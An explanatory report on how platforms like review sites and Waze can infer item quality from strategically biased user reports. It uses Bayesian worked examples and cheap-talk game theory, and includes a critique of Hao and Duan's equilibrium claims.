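# Learning from strategically reported user feedback: how biased reporters change what a platform can infer

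## What is a platform trying to learn from user reports, and why would users misreport?

Learning from strategically reported user feedback is a problem in game theory and economics. A platform wants to know how good an item is (such as a hotel, product, road or post) but cannot test it, so it relies on reports from people who have used it. Some of those people want the platform to believe the item is better or worse than it is. The problem is how the platform should interpret the reports, and what happens when users anticipate that interpretation. Here, "platform" means whoever receives the reports, forms a belief about quality and acts on it, which in some models is a shopper reading reviews.

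Hao and Duan (2023), in *To Save Mobile Crowdsourcing from Cheap-talk*, describe this problem for services such as the travel site Tripadvisor and the navigation app Waze. Each user tries an item, learns whether its quality is high or low, and reports "high" or "low" to the platform. The platform combines these reports with a prior, the probability of high quality before any report arrives, to form a single estimate that may lie anywhere between the two qualities. It does not know the true quality or who is writing. Tripadvisor lets reviewers stay anonymous, Waze drivers can hide their identities, and a traffic report is useful only before anyone has had time to check it.

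This report uses one numerical example throughout. A site has to rate one of 1,000 hotels without having seen it, and 300 of them are good. High quality is worth 1 and low quality is worth 0, and the prior probability of high quality, written p, is 0.3. An honest reporter tells the site what they observed. A biased reporter wants the site's estimate to be higher (upward bias) or lower (downward bias), whatever the true quality.

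### Why users misreport

The most obvious motive is money. Meyer (2018), in *An Italian Man's Fake TripAdvisor Review Scheme Earned Him a Trip to Jail*, reported that a criminal court in Lecce, Italy, gave a nine-month sentence to the owner of PromoSalento, which sold glowing reviews to hospitality businesses. Many businesses get biased reviews without a broker. Tripadvisor (2025) describes owners and employees who post praise of their own business, which it calls review boosting and which made up 54% of the fraud it found in 2024. It also describes businesses that "bribe" customers or "reward" staff for favourable reviews.

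Sellers in online shops also buy reviews. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) reports that they look for reviewers on Facebook and pay for five stars with free products or commissions. Amazon and Tripadvisor took the operators of an Italian site to court in Milan in 2025, alleging that they reimbursed people for products in exchange for five-star reviews. Osborne adds that honest sellers have no recourse when competitors buy reviews, so they feel tempted to buy some too. A bought review is therefore weak evidence that a product is bad, since the product might have earned the same praise anyway.

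Businesses can also gain from false criticism. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, point out that two hotels in the same place are generally substitutes, so each gains when travellers think worse of the other. The direction of the bias depends on who profits. Two books on the same subject may sell better together, so neither author has much reason to attack the other's book, and a breakfast restaurant might gain from false praise of the hotel next door.

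Some people misreport when no money is at stake. The Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again* describes Timothy Connor of Takoma Park, Maryland, whose street got several hundred extra cars an hour because of a road repair some blocks away. Many of the drivers were following navigation apps. Every rush hour, Connor reported a wreck, a speed trap or some other blockage outside his house on Waze, hoping the app would route drivers elsewhere. Waze blocked him within two weeks, and he said the reports "didn't do much". A Waze spokeswoman explained that other drivers who pass the spot soon contradict an invented accident. A hotel site doesn't have people passing by who can correct a false report within minutes.

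A plausible motive to misreport does not establish that users did so, and some stories of misreporting are doubtful. A Miami television station reported that hundreds of police officers were trying to make Waze's data inaccurate, after police elsewhere complained that the app revealed their positions. Naked Security's *Are Miami cops really flooding Waze with fake police sightings?* reports that the police department denied the practice and that Waze found police alerts in the city at their normal rate.

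### Taste, error, bias and sabotage

Honest ratings can mislead a platform because people differ in how they use a rating scale as well as in taste. *Less Can Be More* (2023) gives an example from recommender systems, where some people give five stars to items they enjoy while more conservative raters give three. If the platform has a user's earlier ratings, it can remove much of this difference by comparing the new rating with that user's average.

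People also rate the same item inconsistently. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had users rate the same film trailers several times. Only 35% gave a constant answer, about half used two different ratings for the same trailer, and 15% used three or more. The users had nothing to gain from this inconsistency. Their answers scattered randomly around their real opinions, and nobody chose the direction of the error.

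Strategic bias has a direction. The platform may not know which reviews a hotel's owner wrote, but it knows what the owner would want them to achieve. A saboteur wants the estimate to be wrong and does not care which way. For example, a rival navigation company would be equally happy to see Waze send drivers into a jam or keep them off an empty road. Hao and Duan distinguish biased users from malicious attackers in this way. They accept that a platform cannot learn from attackers and discards their reports, but they argue that biased users are worth learning from.

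All four can produce the same one-star or five-star review. Mayzlin and colleagues reject treating extreme ratings as suspicious, because people who had a very good or very bad experience are particularly inclined to post. Writers of promotional reviews also try to sound like disinterested customers.

A platform would throw out a saboteur's reports, but it has reasons to keep those of a reporter who is merely biased. In the hotel example, an anonymous "high" may come from a satisfied guest or from the owner. The owner would post it whether the hotel was good or bad. His posts therefore add noise, but they are no more likely when the hotel is bad, so they don't cancel the information in guests' reports. His interests also sometimes match the platform's. If his hotel is good, he wants the site to know it, just as Connor would want Waze to know about a real wreck on his street. And a biased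 reporter can influence the platform only if it takes his reports into account, which may give him a reason to be honest some of the time.

None of this helps with a capable saboteur. If the platform raised its estimate after every "high" from him, he would send "high" for bad hotels and "low" for good ones. The platform could learn from a saboteur who always lied by reversing his reports, but once it did so, he would switch again. The only stable outcome is that his messages carry no useful information about quality. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at MIT, gives the general result that when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, communication leaves both no better off than if the messages were noise.

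If the platform were certain that a reporter always wanted a high estimate and cared about nothing else, it would learn nothing from that person's "high" report. Wolitzky lists a case like this among those in which reports convey no information. But biased reports are useful because the platform is usually unsure who wrote them and what the writer wants, or because the writer's interests partly overlap with its own.

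### From a report to an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose, to begin without any strategy, that an honest guest judges a hotel correctly 80% of the time and gets it wrong the other 20%. If one such guest reports on each of the 1,000 hotels, the reports divide like this:

| | "High" reports | "Low" reports | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
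| Good hotels | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Poor hotels | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| All hotels | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Of the 380 hotels with a "high" report, 240 are good. The probability of high quality after a "high" is therefore

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

After a "low" report, the probability that the hotel is good is 60/620, or about 0.10. A "high" report raises it only to 0.63, even though the guest is right four times out of five, because poor hotels are so common that a large share of "high" reports are mistakes about them.

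The two answers, weighted by how often each occurs, average 0.3, which is the prior. The average equals the prior for any reporters, as long as the platform knows how they behave and applies the rule correctly. Biased reporters can make such a platform's estimates for individual hotels less accurate, but they cannot raise its estimates on average. But knowing how reporters behave is difficult. The calculation needed the figures 0.8 and 0.2, and strategic reporters may change what they write once they work out how the platform will interpret it.

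The platform still has to turn a probability into an estimate, and for that it needs a measure of how bad an error is. Hao and Duan use squared error, the square of the gap between the estimate and the truth, as most of this literature does. If the probability of high quality is q and the platform's estimate is a, the expected squared error is

q(1 − a)² + (1 − q)a² = (a − q)² + q(1 − q).

The platform controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when a = q. Since high quality is worth 1 and low quality 0, q is also the expected quality, so the best estimate is the expected quality given the report. With no report, the site in the example should publish 0.3, for an expected squared error of 0.21. The error would be 0.25 if it published 0.5, and 0.3 if it published 0 because most hotels are poor. Jasberg and Sizov derive the same rule for ratings in general, and note that it depends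 on the error measure, since the best estimate under absolute error is the median. Every change in belief changes the estimate under squared error, but the median in the example stays at 0 until the probability of high quality reaches one half, so a report that raised that probability from 0.1 to 0.4 would leave the published rating unchanged.

From here on, the platform's loss means its expected squared error beyond what would remain if it knew the quality type. In the example, knowing the type would remove all error, so the loss is the full expected squared error, which is 0.21 with no report and about 0.14 with one report from the guest who is right 80% of the time. In Hao and Duan's model, a good hotel still gives some people a bad stay, so even a platform that knew the type would make some error in predicting the actual experience. They subtract that error so that the loss counts only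 what better reports could remove.

### Cheap talk, equilibrium and commitment

Economists call communication cheap talk when it is free to send and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes verifiable disclosure as the opposite case, where people can withhold information but cannot lie. Reviews are close to cheap talk on a site where anyone can post. They are less so on a site that accepts reviews only from customers who booked through it, because posting a false review there requires paying for a room.

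The theory of cheap talk goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), though Green and Stokey had circulated a paper on the subject a year earlier. Thomas Schelling had remarked in 1960 that talk works differently between people with common interests and people with opposed ones. Crawford and Sobel analyzed the case where interests partly align. A sender knows the quality, and a receiver acts on the sender's message. The sender prefers a somewhat different action from the one that is best for the receiver.

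An example from Wolitzky's lecture shows why a biased sender won't always report the truth. Quality may be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be 3/16 above the truth. If the receiver believed every message, a sender who saw quality 0 would claim 1/4, because that puts the estimate only 1/16 above the one he wants, while the truth would leave it 3/16 below. The receiver therefore can't believe every message. Vaguer messages can still be credible, and Crawford and Sobel proved that in their model the sender divides the scale into ranges and reveals only which range the quality falls in. They also showed, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are closer, provided they settle on the most informative arrangement available.

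Their receiver knows what the sender wants, whereas a traveller reading an anonymous review doesn't know what the reviewer wants. Mayzlin and colleagues identify this as the difference between promotional reviews and most earlier models of persuasion.

An equilibrium is a combination of reporting strategies and a way for the platform to interpret reports, such that nobody gains by changing only their own part. Each reporter sends the report that serves them best, given how the platform will interpret it. The platform forms its beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to what reporters actually do, then chooses its best estimate given those beliefs.

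Every cheap-talk game has at least one equilibrium in which reports carry no information, called a babbling or uninformative equilibrium. Suppose the site ignores all reviews and publishes 0.3 for every hotel. Reporters then gain nothing by choosing one message over another, so they can write at random, and if they do, the site is right to ignore them. In the example, this leaves the platform with the full loss of 0.21. Some games also have better equilibria, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't guarantee that users and the platform will reach one.

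In cheap talk the platform also cannot commit, which means binding itself in advance to a rule even if it would later do better to break it. It might promise to publish the plain average of all reviews, but if it then distrusted some of the praise, it would do better to discount it. Reporters who foresee this will write for the reading they expect, whatever the platform has promised. Wolitzky notes that a receiver who can commit can bring about more outcomes than one who cannot, because the rule no longer has to be what the receiver would choose after hearing the message. For instance, a site could bind itself to ignore for a year every review from an account that had once posted a false one, even reviews it would later want to use.

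## How should a platform read one report when it knows the share of biased reporters?

The simplest biased reporters always give the same report. Suppose a share u of reporters write "high" about every item and a share d write "low" about every item. Everyone else is honest and, for now, observes quality without error. The platform knows both shares but cannot tell which type of reporter wrote a given report. The next section covers whether biased reporters would still behave this way if they anticipated how the platform interprets reports.

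Platforms rarely know the shares exactly, but some surveys set them by design. *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* (2019) describes a way of asking about sensitive traits that Richard Morton and Robert Boruch proposed almost simultaneously. Each respondent turns a digital spinner, and where it stops determines whether they answer truthfully, always say "yes" or always say "no". The designers chose the three probabilities, so they know u and d, but they still can't tell whether a particular "yes" is truthful or was required by the spinner. A hotel site with one anonymous review has the same difficulty and also doesn't know the probabilities.

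### The two readings

A good item gets a "high" report from everyone except the people who always write "low", so the probability of a "high" is 1 − d. A poor item gets a "high" only from the people who always write it, so the probability is u. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of high quality after a "high" report:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)u].

A good item gets a "low" report with probability d, and a poor item gets one with probability 1 − u. After a "low" report, the probability of high quality is therefore

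pd / [pd + (1 − p)(1 − u)].

On the 0-to-1 scale, these probabilities are also the platform's best estimates.

In the running example, suppose 30% of reviewers praise every hotel and none attack every hotel, so u = 0.3 and d = 0. If the site receives one review of each of its 1,000 hotels, all 300 good hotels get a "high", and so do 210 of the 700 poor ones. Of these 510 "high" reviews, 300 are about good hotels, so the site should read each one as a 300/510, or 0.59, probability that the hotel is good. The other 490 reviews are "low" and all concern poor hotels, so the site should read each one as a probability of 0.

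Doctors use the same formula to interpret test results. A test's sensitivity is the probability that a sick patient tests positive, which corresponds to 1 − d. Its specificity is the probability that a healthy patient tests negative, which corresponds to 1 − u. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* uses a test with 98% sensitivity and 16% specificity. Its result is as informative as one report from a crowd in which 84% of people always write "high", 2% always write "low" and 14% are honest. With a prior of 0.3, a positive result would raise the probability of disease only to 0.33, while a negative one would lower it to 0.05. The article treats sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test. A platform can't assume that u and d are stable, since people can start or stop posting false reviews as the rewards change.

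The calculation can also include honest mistakes. Suppose the honest 70% are right about a hotel only 80% of the time, like the guest in the previous section. A good hotel then gets a "high" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, and a poor one with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The probability that a hotel is good given a "high" is now 0.46, down from 0.59 when honest reviewers made no mistakes. Given a "low", it is 0.10, the same as when every reviewer was honest but fallible, because an upward-biased reviewer never writes a "low".

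*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analyzes this combination of bias and error with a prior of one half. A decision maker hears from an adviser who may share the decision maker's aims or may always want a higher action, and even a well-meaning adviser sometimes has the wrong information. In the last period of the game, when the adviser has no future reputation to protect, the decision maker gives a favourable message more weight the more likely the adviser is to be well-meaning. An unfavourable message has the same effect whatever the adviser's reputation, because only a well-meaning adviser would send it.

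### Other scales and more than two levels of quality

The formulas do not depend on quality being worth 0 or 1. If a poor hotel is worth L, a good one is worth H, and q is the probability of high quality after the report, the best estimate is

L + q(H − L).

Every squared error is multiplied by (H − L)². For example, if poor hotels deserve two stars and good ones four, the site should read a favourable review as 2 + 0.59 × 2, or about 3.2 stars. Each loss given below would then be four times as large.

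With more than two levels of quality, it helps to split the reading into two parts. Let w be the probability that the writer is honest, given what they wrote. The platform's estimate is

w × (the estimate if the writer is honest) + (1 − w) × (the prior average),

since a report that someone would have written about any item leaves the platform with its prior. Imagine a site where half of the hotels are worth 0, 30% are worth 0.5 and 20% are worth 1, so that the average is 0.35. One reviewer in ten gives every hotel the top rating. Among 1,000 reviews, 100 top ratings come from these reviewers and 180 from honest guests, so w is 180/280, or 0.64. The site should read a top rating as 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.35, or about 0.77. It can take a middle rating literally, because only honest guests give one.

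*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) derives this kind of average from axioms about choice. Its agent is given a description of how a source produces messages, trusts that description only partly, and keeps an alternative in mind. Each message changes both the agent's belief about the world and its trust in the source. For the platform, the description is that the reporter is honest, and the alternative is that the reporter always writes "high".

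Noor and Yang point out that a message can arouse suspicion because it is rare. If a work acquaintance emails to ask for money, the request is so unusual that the recipient may conclude that the email is a scam. Praise is suspect for the same reason on a site where few items are good. Suppose the share of biased guests is u = 0.1. If the prior probability that an item is good is 0.3, honest guests write 270 of every 370 favourable reviews, and a favourable review raises the probability to 0.81. If the prior is 0.05, honest guests write only 45 of every 145 favourable reviews, and the probability after a favourable review is 0.34, because honest guests have fewer good items to praise while the share of biased guests is the same.

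### How praise loses its value

The next table keeps d at 0 and the prior at 0.3, and changes only the share of reviewers who praise everything.

| Share who always write "high" (u) | Reading after "high" | Reading after "low" | "Low" reviews per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 700 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0 | 630 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0 | 490 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0 | 350 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0 | 70 |
| 1 | 0.30 | none arrive | 0 |

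The first biased reviewers reduce the value of praise the most. With d = 0, raising u from 0 to 0.1 lowers the probability that a praised hotel is good by 0.19, whereas raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers it by 0.14. Before any review, the odds that a hotel is good are 3 to 7, and a favourable review multiplies them by 1/u. It multiplies the odds by ten when one reviewer in ten praises everything, but only by two when half of them do. At u = 1, it leaves the odds unchanged.

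A "low" review remains fully credible in every row where one can occur, but such reviews become rare as the share of biased reporters grows. If 90% of reviewers praise everything, a site can identify only 70 of its 700 poor hotels with certainty. The other 630 get the same favorable review as the 300 good hotels, so each of these 930 hotels has a 0.32 probability of being good.

Nguyen (2026), in *Suspicious Perfection*, finds the same combination in a model where sellers pay to raise their displayed ratings and buyers know that they do. The platform gives sellers with the top rating an extra reward, such as better placement. As that reward grows, nearly every seller ends up displaying the top rating, and the quality buyers infer from it falls towards the average for all sellers. The rating just below the top still means what it would without inflation, and buyers may trust it more than a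 perfect score, but hardly any seller displays it. Nguyen concludes that buyers can correct for inflated ratings and still be unable to recover the distinctions that inflation removed. The hotel site faces this limit when u is 0.3. Its estimates are right on average, but it can't tell which 210 of the 510 praised hotels are poor.

### Why the direction of bias matters

The platform has to give the same estimate to every hotel with the same report, so its loss depends on which hotels are grouped together. If a group contains g good hotels and b poor ones, the best estimate is g/(g + b), and the squared errors add up to gb/(g + b). With 30% upward bias, 300 good hotels and 210 poor ones get "high" reviews, so their squared errors total 300 × 210/510, or about 124. The "low" group contains only poor hotels and adds no error, so the loss across all 1,000 hotels is about 0.124 per hotel.

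If the same 30% of reviewers attack every hotel instead, the "low" group contains 90 good hotels and 700 poor ones. The total is 90 × 700/790, or about 80, so the loss is 0.080.

| The biased 30% | Reading after "high" | Reading after "low" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All push up | 0.59 | 0 | 0.124 |
| All push down | 1 | 0.11 | 0.080 |
| Half push each way | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.116 |

The first two rows differ because of the prior. A biased review is false only when it contradicts the hotel's quality. Since 70% of hotels are poor, reviewers who praise every hotel are wrong 70% of the time and produce 210 false reviews, while reviewers who attack every hotel are wrong 30% of the time and produce 90.

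A false low review does more harm than a false high one, so the loss does not fall in proportion to the number of false reviews. A good hotel with a false "low" gets an estimate of 0.11, far below its true value of 1. A false "high" does less harm because good and bad hotels both receive high reviews, so the site already gives them a cautious estimate of 0.59. At a prior of one half, 30% bias in either direction produces the same loss, 0.115. Above one half, the order reverses and downward bias does more harm. If 70% of the hotels were good, the loss would be 0.080 for upward bias and 0.124 for downward bias, so a site with mostly good items should worry more about false low reviews.

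It might seem that opposite biases would cancel when half of the biased reviewers push each way. They cannot cancel in a single report, which comes from only one person. The third row shows a loss of 0.116, not far below that of purely upward bias, because both reports are now doubtful. When all the bias runs upward, the site at least knows that every "low" is honest. With bias in both directions it has no such certainty, and the general formula for the loss has a term for each report:

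p(1 − p) × {(1 − d)u / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)u] + d(1 − u) / [pd + (1 − p)(1 − u)]}.

With only upward bias, this reduces to p(1 − p)u / [p + (1 − p)u], and with only downward bias, it reduces to p(1 − p)d / [(1 − p) + pd].

Hao and Duan derive these formulas from a model with one user who is certain to be biased, upward with probability q+. Equation 33 gives the platform's readings when an upward-biased user always writes "high" and a downward-biased user reports honestly, so u = q+ and d = 0. Equation 32 gives them when a downward-biased user always writes "low" and an upward-biased user reports honestly, so u = 0 and d = 1 − q+. Equation 40 takes the larger of the two resulting losses, because Hao and Duan judge the platform by its worst equilibrium. When q+ and the prior are both 0.3, the loss is 0.124 in the first case and 0.162 in the second, where 70% of reports are automatically "low".

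### Discounting, ignoring and believing

Discounting by Bayes' rule requires the platform to know u. It could avoid the calculation by ignoring every review and publishing the prior, or by taking every review at face value and publishing 1 after a "high" and 0 after a "low". With upward bias only, the three policies have these losses:

| Share who always write "high" (u) | Discounting | Ignoring | Face value |
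|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.124 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.162 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.203 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

Ignoring reviews gives an expected loss of p(1 − p), whatever the share of biased reviewers. Taking them at face value gives an expected loss of (1 − p)u, because the site makes an error of 1 on every poor hotel that a biased reviewer has praised and no error on any other. Taking reviews at face value is therefore worse than ignoring them when u, the share of reviewers who praise everything, exceeds p, the share of hotels that are good. This threshold is 30% in the example and would be 5% on a site where only one item in twenty is good.

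Discounting a report is never worse than taking it at face value or ignoring it. The result is close to face value when u is small and close to ignoring the report when u is large. Discounting has the greatest advantage over the better alternative when u equals p, where both alternatives have a loss of 0.21 in the example and discounting has a loss of 0.124. A platform therefore gains little from calculating the exact discount if very few or almost all of its reporters are biased.

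Downward bias does much less harm to a naive platform in this example. Taking a "low" at face value gives an expected loss of pd, which exceeds the p(1 − p) from ignoring reports only when d is greater than 1 − p. The hotel site could therefore believe all criticism and still do better than ignoring its reviews unless at least 70% of its reviewers were automatic attackers. With d at 0.3, the loss from taking reports at face value is 0.09, only slightly more than the 0.080 from discounting them.

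Taking reports at face value also changes the average estimate the site publishes. With u = 0.3, the mean would rise from 0.3 to 0.51, so the biased reviewers would succeed in making the hotels look better as a group. A platform that discounts reports correctly keeps the mean at 0.3.

People often make the face-value mistake with medical tests, concluding that a patient who tests positive almost certainly has the disease. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a prostate cancer test that is positive for about 86% of patients who have the disease. The chance that a patient with a positive result has cancer also depends on how many healthy people test positive and how common the disease is, just as the reading of praise depends on u and p.

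Readers discount reviews to some extent. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, had 10,000 people in the United Kingdom choose among five equally priced products on an imitation of Amazon. Inflated star ratings drew shoppers towards the worst product, but had no meaningful effect on people who said they didn't trust reviews. The other shoppers may also have discounted the ratings, because even a shopper who discounted perfectly would move towards a praised product, as the hotel site's estimate moves from 0.3 to 0.59, and would sometimes end up with a bad one.

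Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* compares how much people discounted recommendations with how much they should have. In its laboratory game, an expert recommended one of two options, and the decision maker could also reject both. When decision makers knew that the expert earned more from one option, they discounted recommendations for it slightly too much. An earlier experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had found that people discounted known biases too little. When Chung and Harbaugh's decision makers were unsure whether the expert was biased, unbiased experts tended to recommend the option that a biased expert would not, to be more persuasive. Decision makers then trusted those recommendations too much. They had more trouble anticipating how unbiased experts would react to suspicion than adjusting for a known bias.

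### Using the right share

The share in the formula for praise is the share of poor items that receive an automatic "high". It equals the overall share of biased reporters only if they are equally common among good and poor items. Nguyen's model similarly assumes that, among sellers who would honestly earn the same rating, good and bad ones inflate it at the same rate. The evidence Nguyen cites suggests that real manipulation is less even. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found that the products with purchased Amazon reviews were mostly low-quality, and Luca and Zervas found that restaurants with weak reputations were more likely to post fake praise.

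A site can misread praise even if it has counted its biased reviewers correctly, because they may not be spread evenly across hotels. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 hotel reviews come from people who always write "high", and all 300 are of poor hotels. The site then has 300 favourable reviews of good hotels and 300 of poor ones, so a favourable review implies a 0.5 probability that the hotel is good. If the site assumed that the biased reviewers were spread evenly, it would publish 0.59. To avoid this error, it would need to measure how often poor hotels receive praise, for example by inspecting a sample of hotels and comparing the results with their reviews.

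A platform that estimates u from the false reports it has caught will usually underestimate it. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026) study this problem in *Dynamic Persuasion*, using a seller of refurbished phones who always describes good phones as good and sometimes describes poor ones as good too. Buyers interpret a favourable description with the formula above, p / [p + (1 − p)u], where u is now the probability that the seller lies about a poor phone. The interpretation is the same whether three sellers in ten always lie about poor phones or every seller lies about three poor phones in ten.

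Buyers infer u from a public honesty score, which rises whenever the seller admits that a phone is poor but falls only when someone detects a lie. If the seller lies about 30% of poor phones and others detect 30% of those lies, then for every 100 poor phones the record contains 70 honest descriptions and 9 detected lies. The score settles around 70/79, or 0.89, which implies a lying rate of 11%. If the prior chance that a phone is good is 0.3, a buyer who accepts that rate gives a praised phone a 0.79 chance of being good, instead of the correct 0.59.

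Buyers who know the detection rate can correct the error. If r is the score and γ the share of lies that others detect, the true lying rate is (1 − r) / [1 − (1 − γ)r], which recovers the 30%. Arcaklioglu and Eksin calculate that, with the prior and detection rate both at 0.3, a seller who manages the score well sells in 42% of periods when buyers take the score at face value and in 30% when they correct it. A hotel site that made the same mistake about its reviewers would have a loss of about 0.144, which is more than the 0.124 with the correct share but well below the 0.21 from ignoring its reviews or believing them all.

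## Can a platform learn anything if every reporter is biased?

In the last section, all the information came from honest reporters, and biased reporters diluted it. Without honest reporters, a platform can learn from reports only if biased reporters sometimes have a reason to tell the truth. If users' observations contain any error, reporters who care only about moving the estimate reveal nothing, however many of them there are. This contradicts Hao and Duan's claim that one of the two bias types does sometimes have a reason to tell the truth, and that a platform with enough reports can therefore learn the quality almost perfectly. The error in their claim can be shown with a single report.

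### A game without honest users

In Hao and Duan's game, N users see an item's quality without error. Each user has a private bias, independent of the quality, that is upward with a known probability and otherwise downward. An upward-biased user's payoff is the platform's estimate, and a downward-biased user's is the negative of it, so neither cares about accuracy. All users report at the same time, and then the platform chooses its estimate. In the main version of the game, which the calculations below use, the two biases are equally likely.

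A user has four possible strategies: report honestly, always write "high", always write "low", or write the opposite of what they saw. Hao and Duan assume that users with the same bias follow the same strategy, which leaves 16 combinations. They reject twelve and claim that the other four are equilibria for any number of users.

| Upward-biased users | Downward-biased users | What the platform concludes |
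|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | Always write "low" | A single "high" proves high quality |
| Always write "high" | Report honestly | A single "low" proves low quality |
| Write the opposite | Always write "high" | A single "low" proves high quality |
| Always write "low" | Write the opposite | A single "high" proves low quality |

The bottom two rows are the top two with the words "high" and "low" swapped, so only two arrangements need checking. In each, reporters with one bias tell the truth and reporters with the other write the same thing about every item.

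If users did behave this way, more reports would help enormously. Suppose upward-biased users are honest and downward-biased users always write "low". A good hotel then gets at least one "high" unless all N of its reviewers happen to be downward-biased, which has probability 1/2ᴺ. One "high" settles the matter, because nobody writes it about a poor hotel. Hao and Duan's Theorem 1 gives the loss in the worse of the two arrangements. With high quality worth 1 and low quality worth 0, it is the larger of

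p(1 − p) / [p + 2ᴺ(1 − p)] and p(1 − p) / [2ᴺp + (1 − p)].

Both expressions fall towards zero as N grows. The next table compares the theorem's policy with two simpler ones at a prior of 0.3. Under majority voting, the platform publishes 1 if most reports are "high", 0 if most are "low", and the prior if there is a tie.

| Reports per hotel (N) | Theorem 1 | Majority voting | Ignoring reports |
|---|---|---|---|
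| 1 | 0.162 | 0.500 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.355 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.500 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.0007 | 0.429 | 0.21 |

Majority voting does badly because Hao and Duan assume that users facing it always write what suits their bias. The majority therefore depends only on which bias is more common among a hotel's reviewers. With an odd number of reviewers, the site publishes 0 or 1 with equal probability and is wrong half the time. Ties make the result slightly better because the site then publishes 0.3.

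However, the comparison changes the users' behavior as well as the site's method. Under majority voting all users write blindly, while under Theorem 1 half of them are honest. If users wrote blindly in both cases, a site that applied Bayes' rule would publish 0.3 for every hotel and have a loss of 0.21, the same as if it ignored the reports. The improvement over ignoring reports therefore depends entirely on whether some biased users would be honest.

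### Checking the claim with one report

Suppose again that upward-biased users are honest and downward-biased users always write "low", and that the site receives one report on each of its 1,000 hotels. Of the 300 good hotels, 150 have an upward-biased reviewer and get a "high". The other 150 good hotels and all 700 poor ones get a "low". The site should therefore put the probability that a hotel is good at 1 after a "high" and at 150/850, or 0.176, after a "low".

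Suppose an upward-biased user has stayed at a poor hotel. If he honestly writes "low", the site publishes 0.176. If he writes "high", it publishes 1, because under this arrangement only good hotels should receive that report, and the site has no way to check. Lying raises the estimate by 0.824 and carries no penalty, so honesty is not his best response and the arrangement is not an equilibrium.

The other arrangement fails in the same way. If upward-biased users always write "high" and downward-biased users are honest, half of all reports are "high" regardless of the hotel's quality. As in the previous section, the site's estimate is then 0.46 after a "high" and 0 after a "low". A downward-biased user who has stayed at a good hotel can therefore lower the site's estimate from 0.46 to 0 by writing "low".

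Hao and Duan argue that an upward-biased user loses little by admitting low quality, because the platform may still suspect that the hotel is good and that downward-biased users wrote the "low" reports. In the example, that suspicion keeps the platform's estimate at only 0.176, and it weakens as the number of reviewers grows. When ten reviewers all write "low", the estimate is about 0.0004, and any one of them could have raised it to 1. The incentive to lie grows with the number of reports, while the loss in Theorem 1 shrinks.

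### How the proof reaches a different answer

Hao and Duan's Definition 1 is the usual definition of equilibrium, which holds the platform's reading fixed when a user considers a different report. The calculations above follow that definition, but the proofs in Hao and Duan's Appendices B and C do not. The proofs compare a user's average payoffs under two of the 16 combinations, each calculated with the platform's best reading of that combination. In effect, all users with the same bias change strategy together, and the platform adjusts its reading before their reports arrive.

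The next table shows how much this matters when each hotel has one report and downward-biased users always write "low". It gives the average estimate for the hotels that upward-biased users review.

| Upward-biased users' strategy | Platform adjusts its reading | Reading stays at 1 and 0.176 |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Always write "high" | 0.30 | 1 |
| Always write "low" | 0.30 | 0.18 |
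| Write the opposite | 0.14 | 0.75 |

Honesty is best in the middle column, but always writing "high" is best in the right-hand column, which is the one Definition 1 requires. Upward-biased users as a group want the site to trust their praise, which it would do only if they never praised poor hotels. But each of them does better by praising a poor hotel while the others' honesty keeps "high" credible.

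Appendix C checks the wrong users for the arrangement in which downward-biased users are honest. Hao and Duan ask whether upward-biased users would switch from always writing "high" to writing the opposite of what they saw. Upward-biased users would not switch under either way of calculating. The downward-biased users are the ones tempted to change their behavior, because dishonest reporting can turn a 0.46 into a 0.

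The appendices describe a game in which users can commit to a reporting rule that the platform sees. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, draw the same distinction for a single sender. Their "commitment protocol" meets every condition for an equilibrium, except that the sender might do better with a different message. Hao and Duan's arrangements could arise, for example, if two programs wrote all the reviews and the site could read the code of both but couldn't tell which program had written a given review. With one report and evenly split biases, neither owner would then want to change their program's rule. An anonymous traveller has no comparable way to commit to a rule.

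Hao and Duan say that users care about their average payoff over the long run, but the claim still fails. As long as the platform interprets reports the same way, a user who always writes "high" gets an average estimate of 1. The platform might eventually notice that praise had become unreliable, but a single anonymous user has little effect on that and would still prefer to write "high" today.

In the same paper, Hao and Duan also consider a platform that announces in advance the estimate it will draw from each of the two reports. They look for a pair of estimates that would lead users of either bias to tell the truth about a single item. They find that the two estimates must be equal, so the platform might as well ignore the report. The pair 0.176 and 1 doesn't work because the two estimates differ. A later section covers the rule they propose for several periods.

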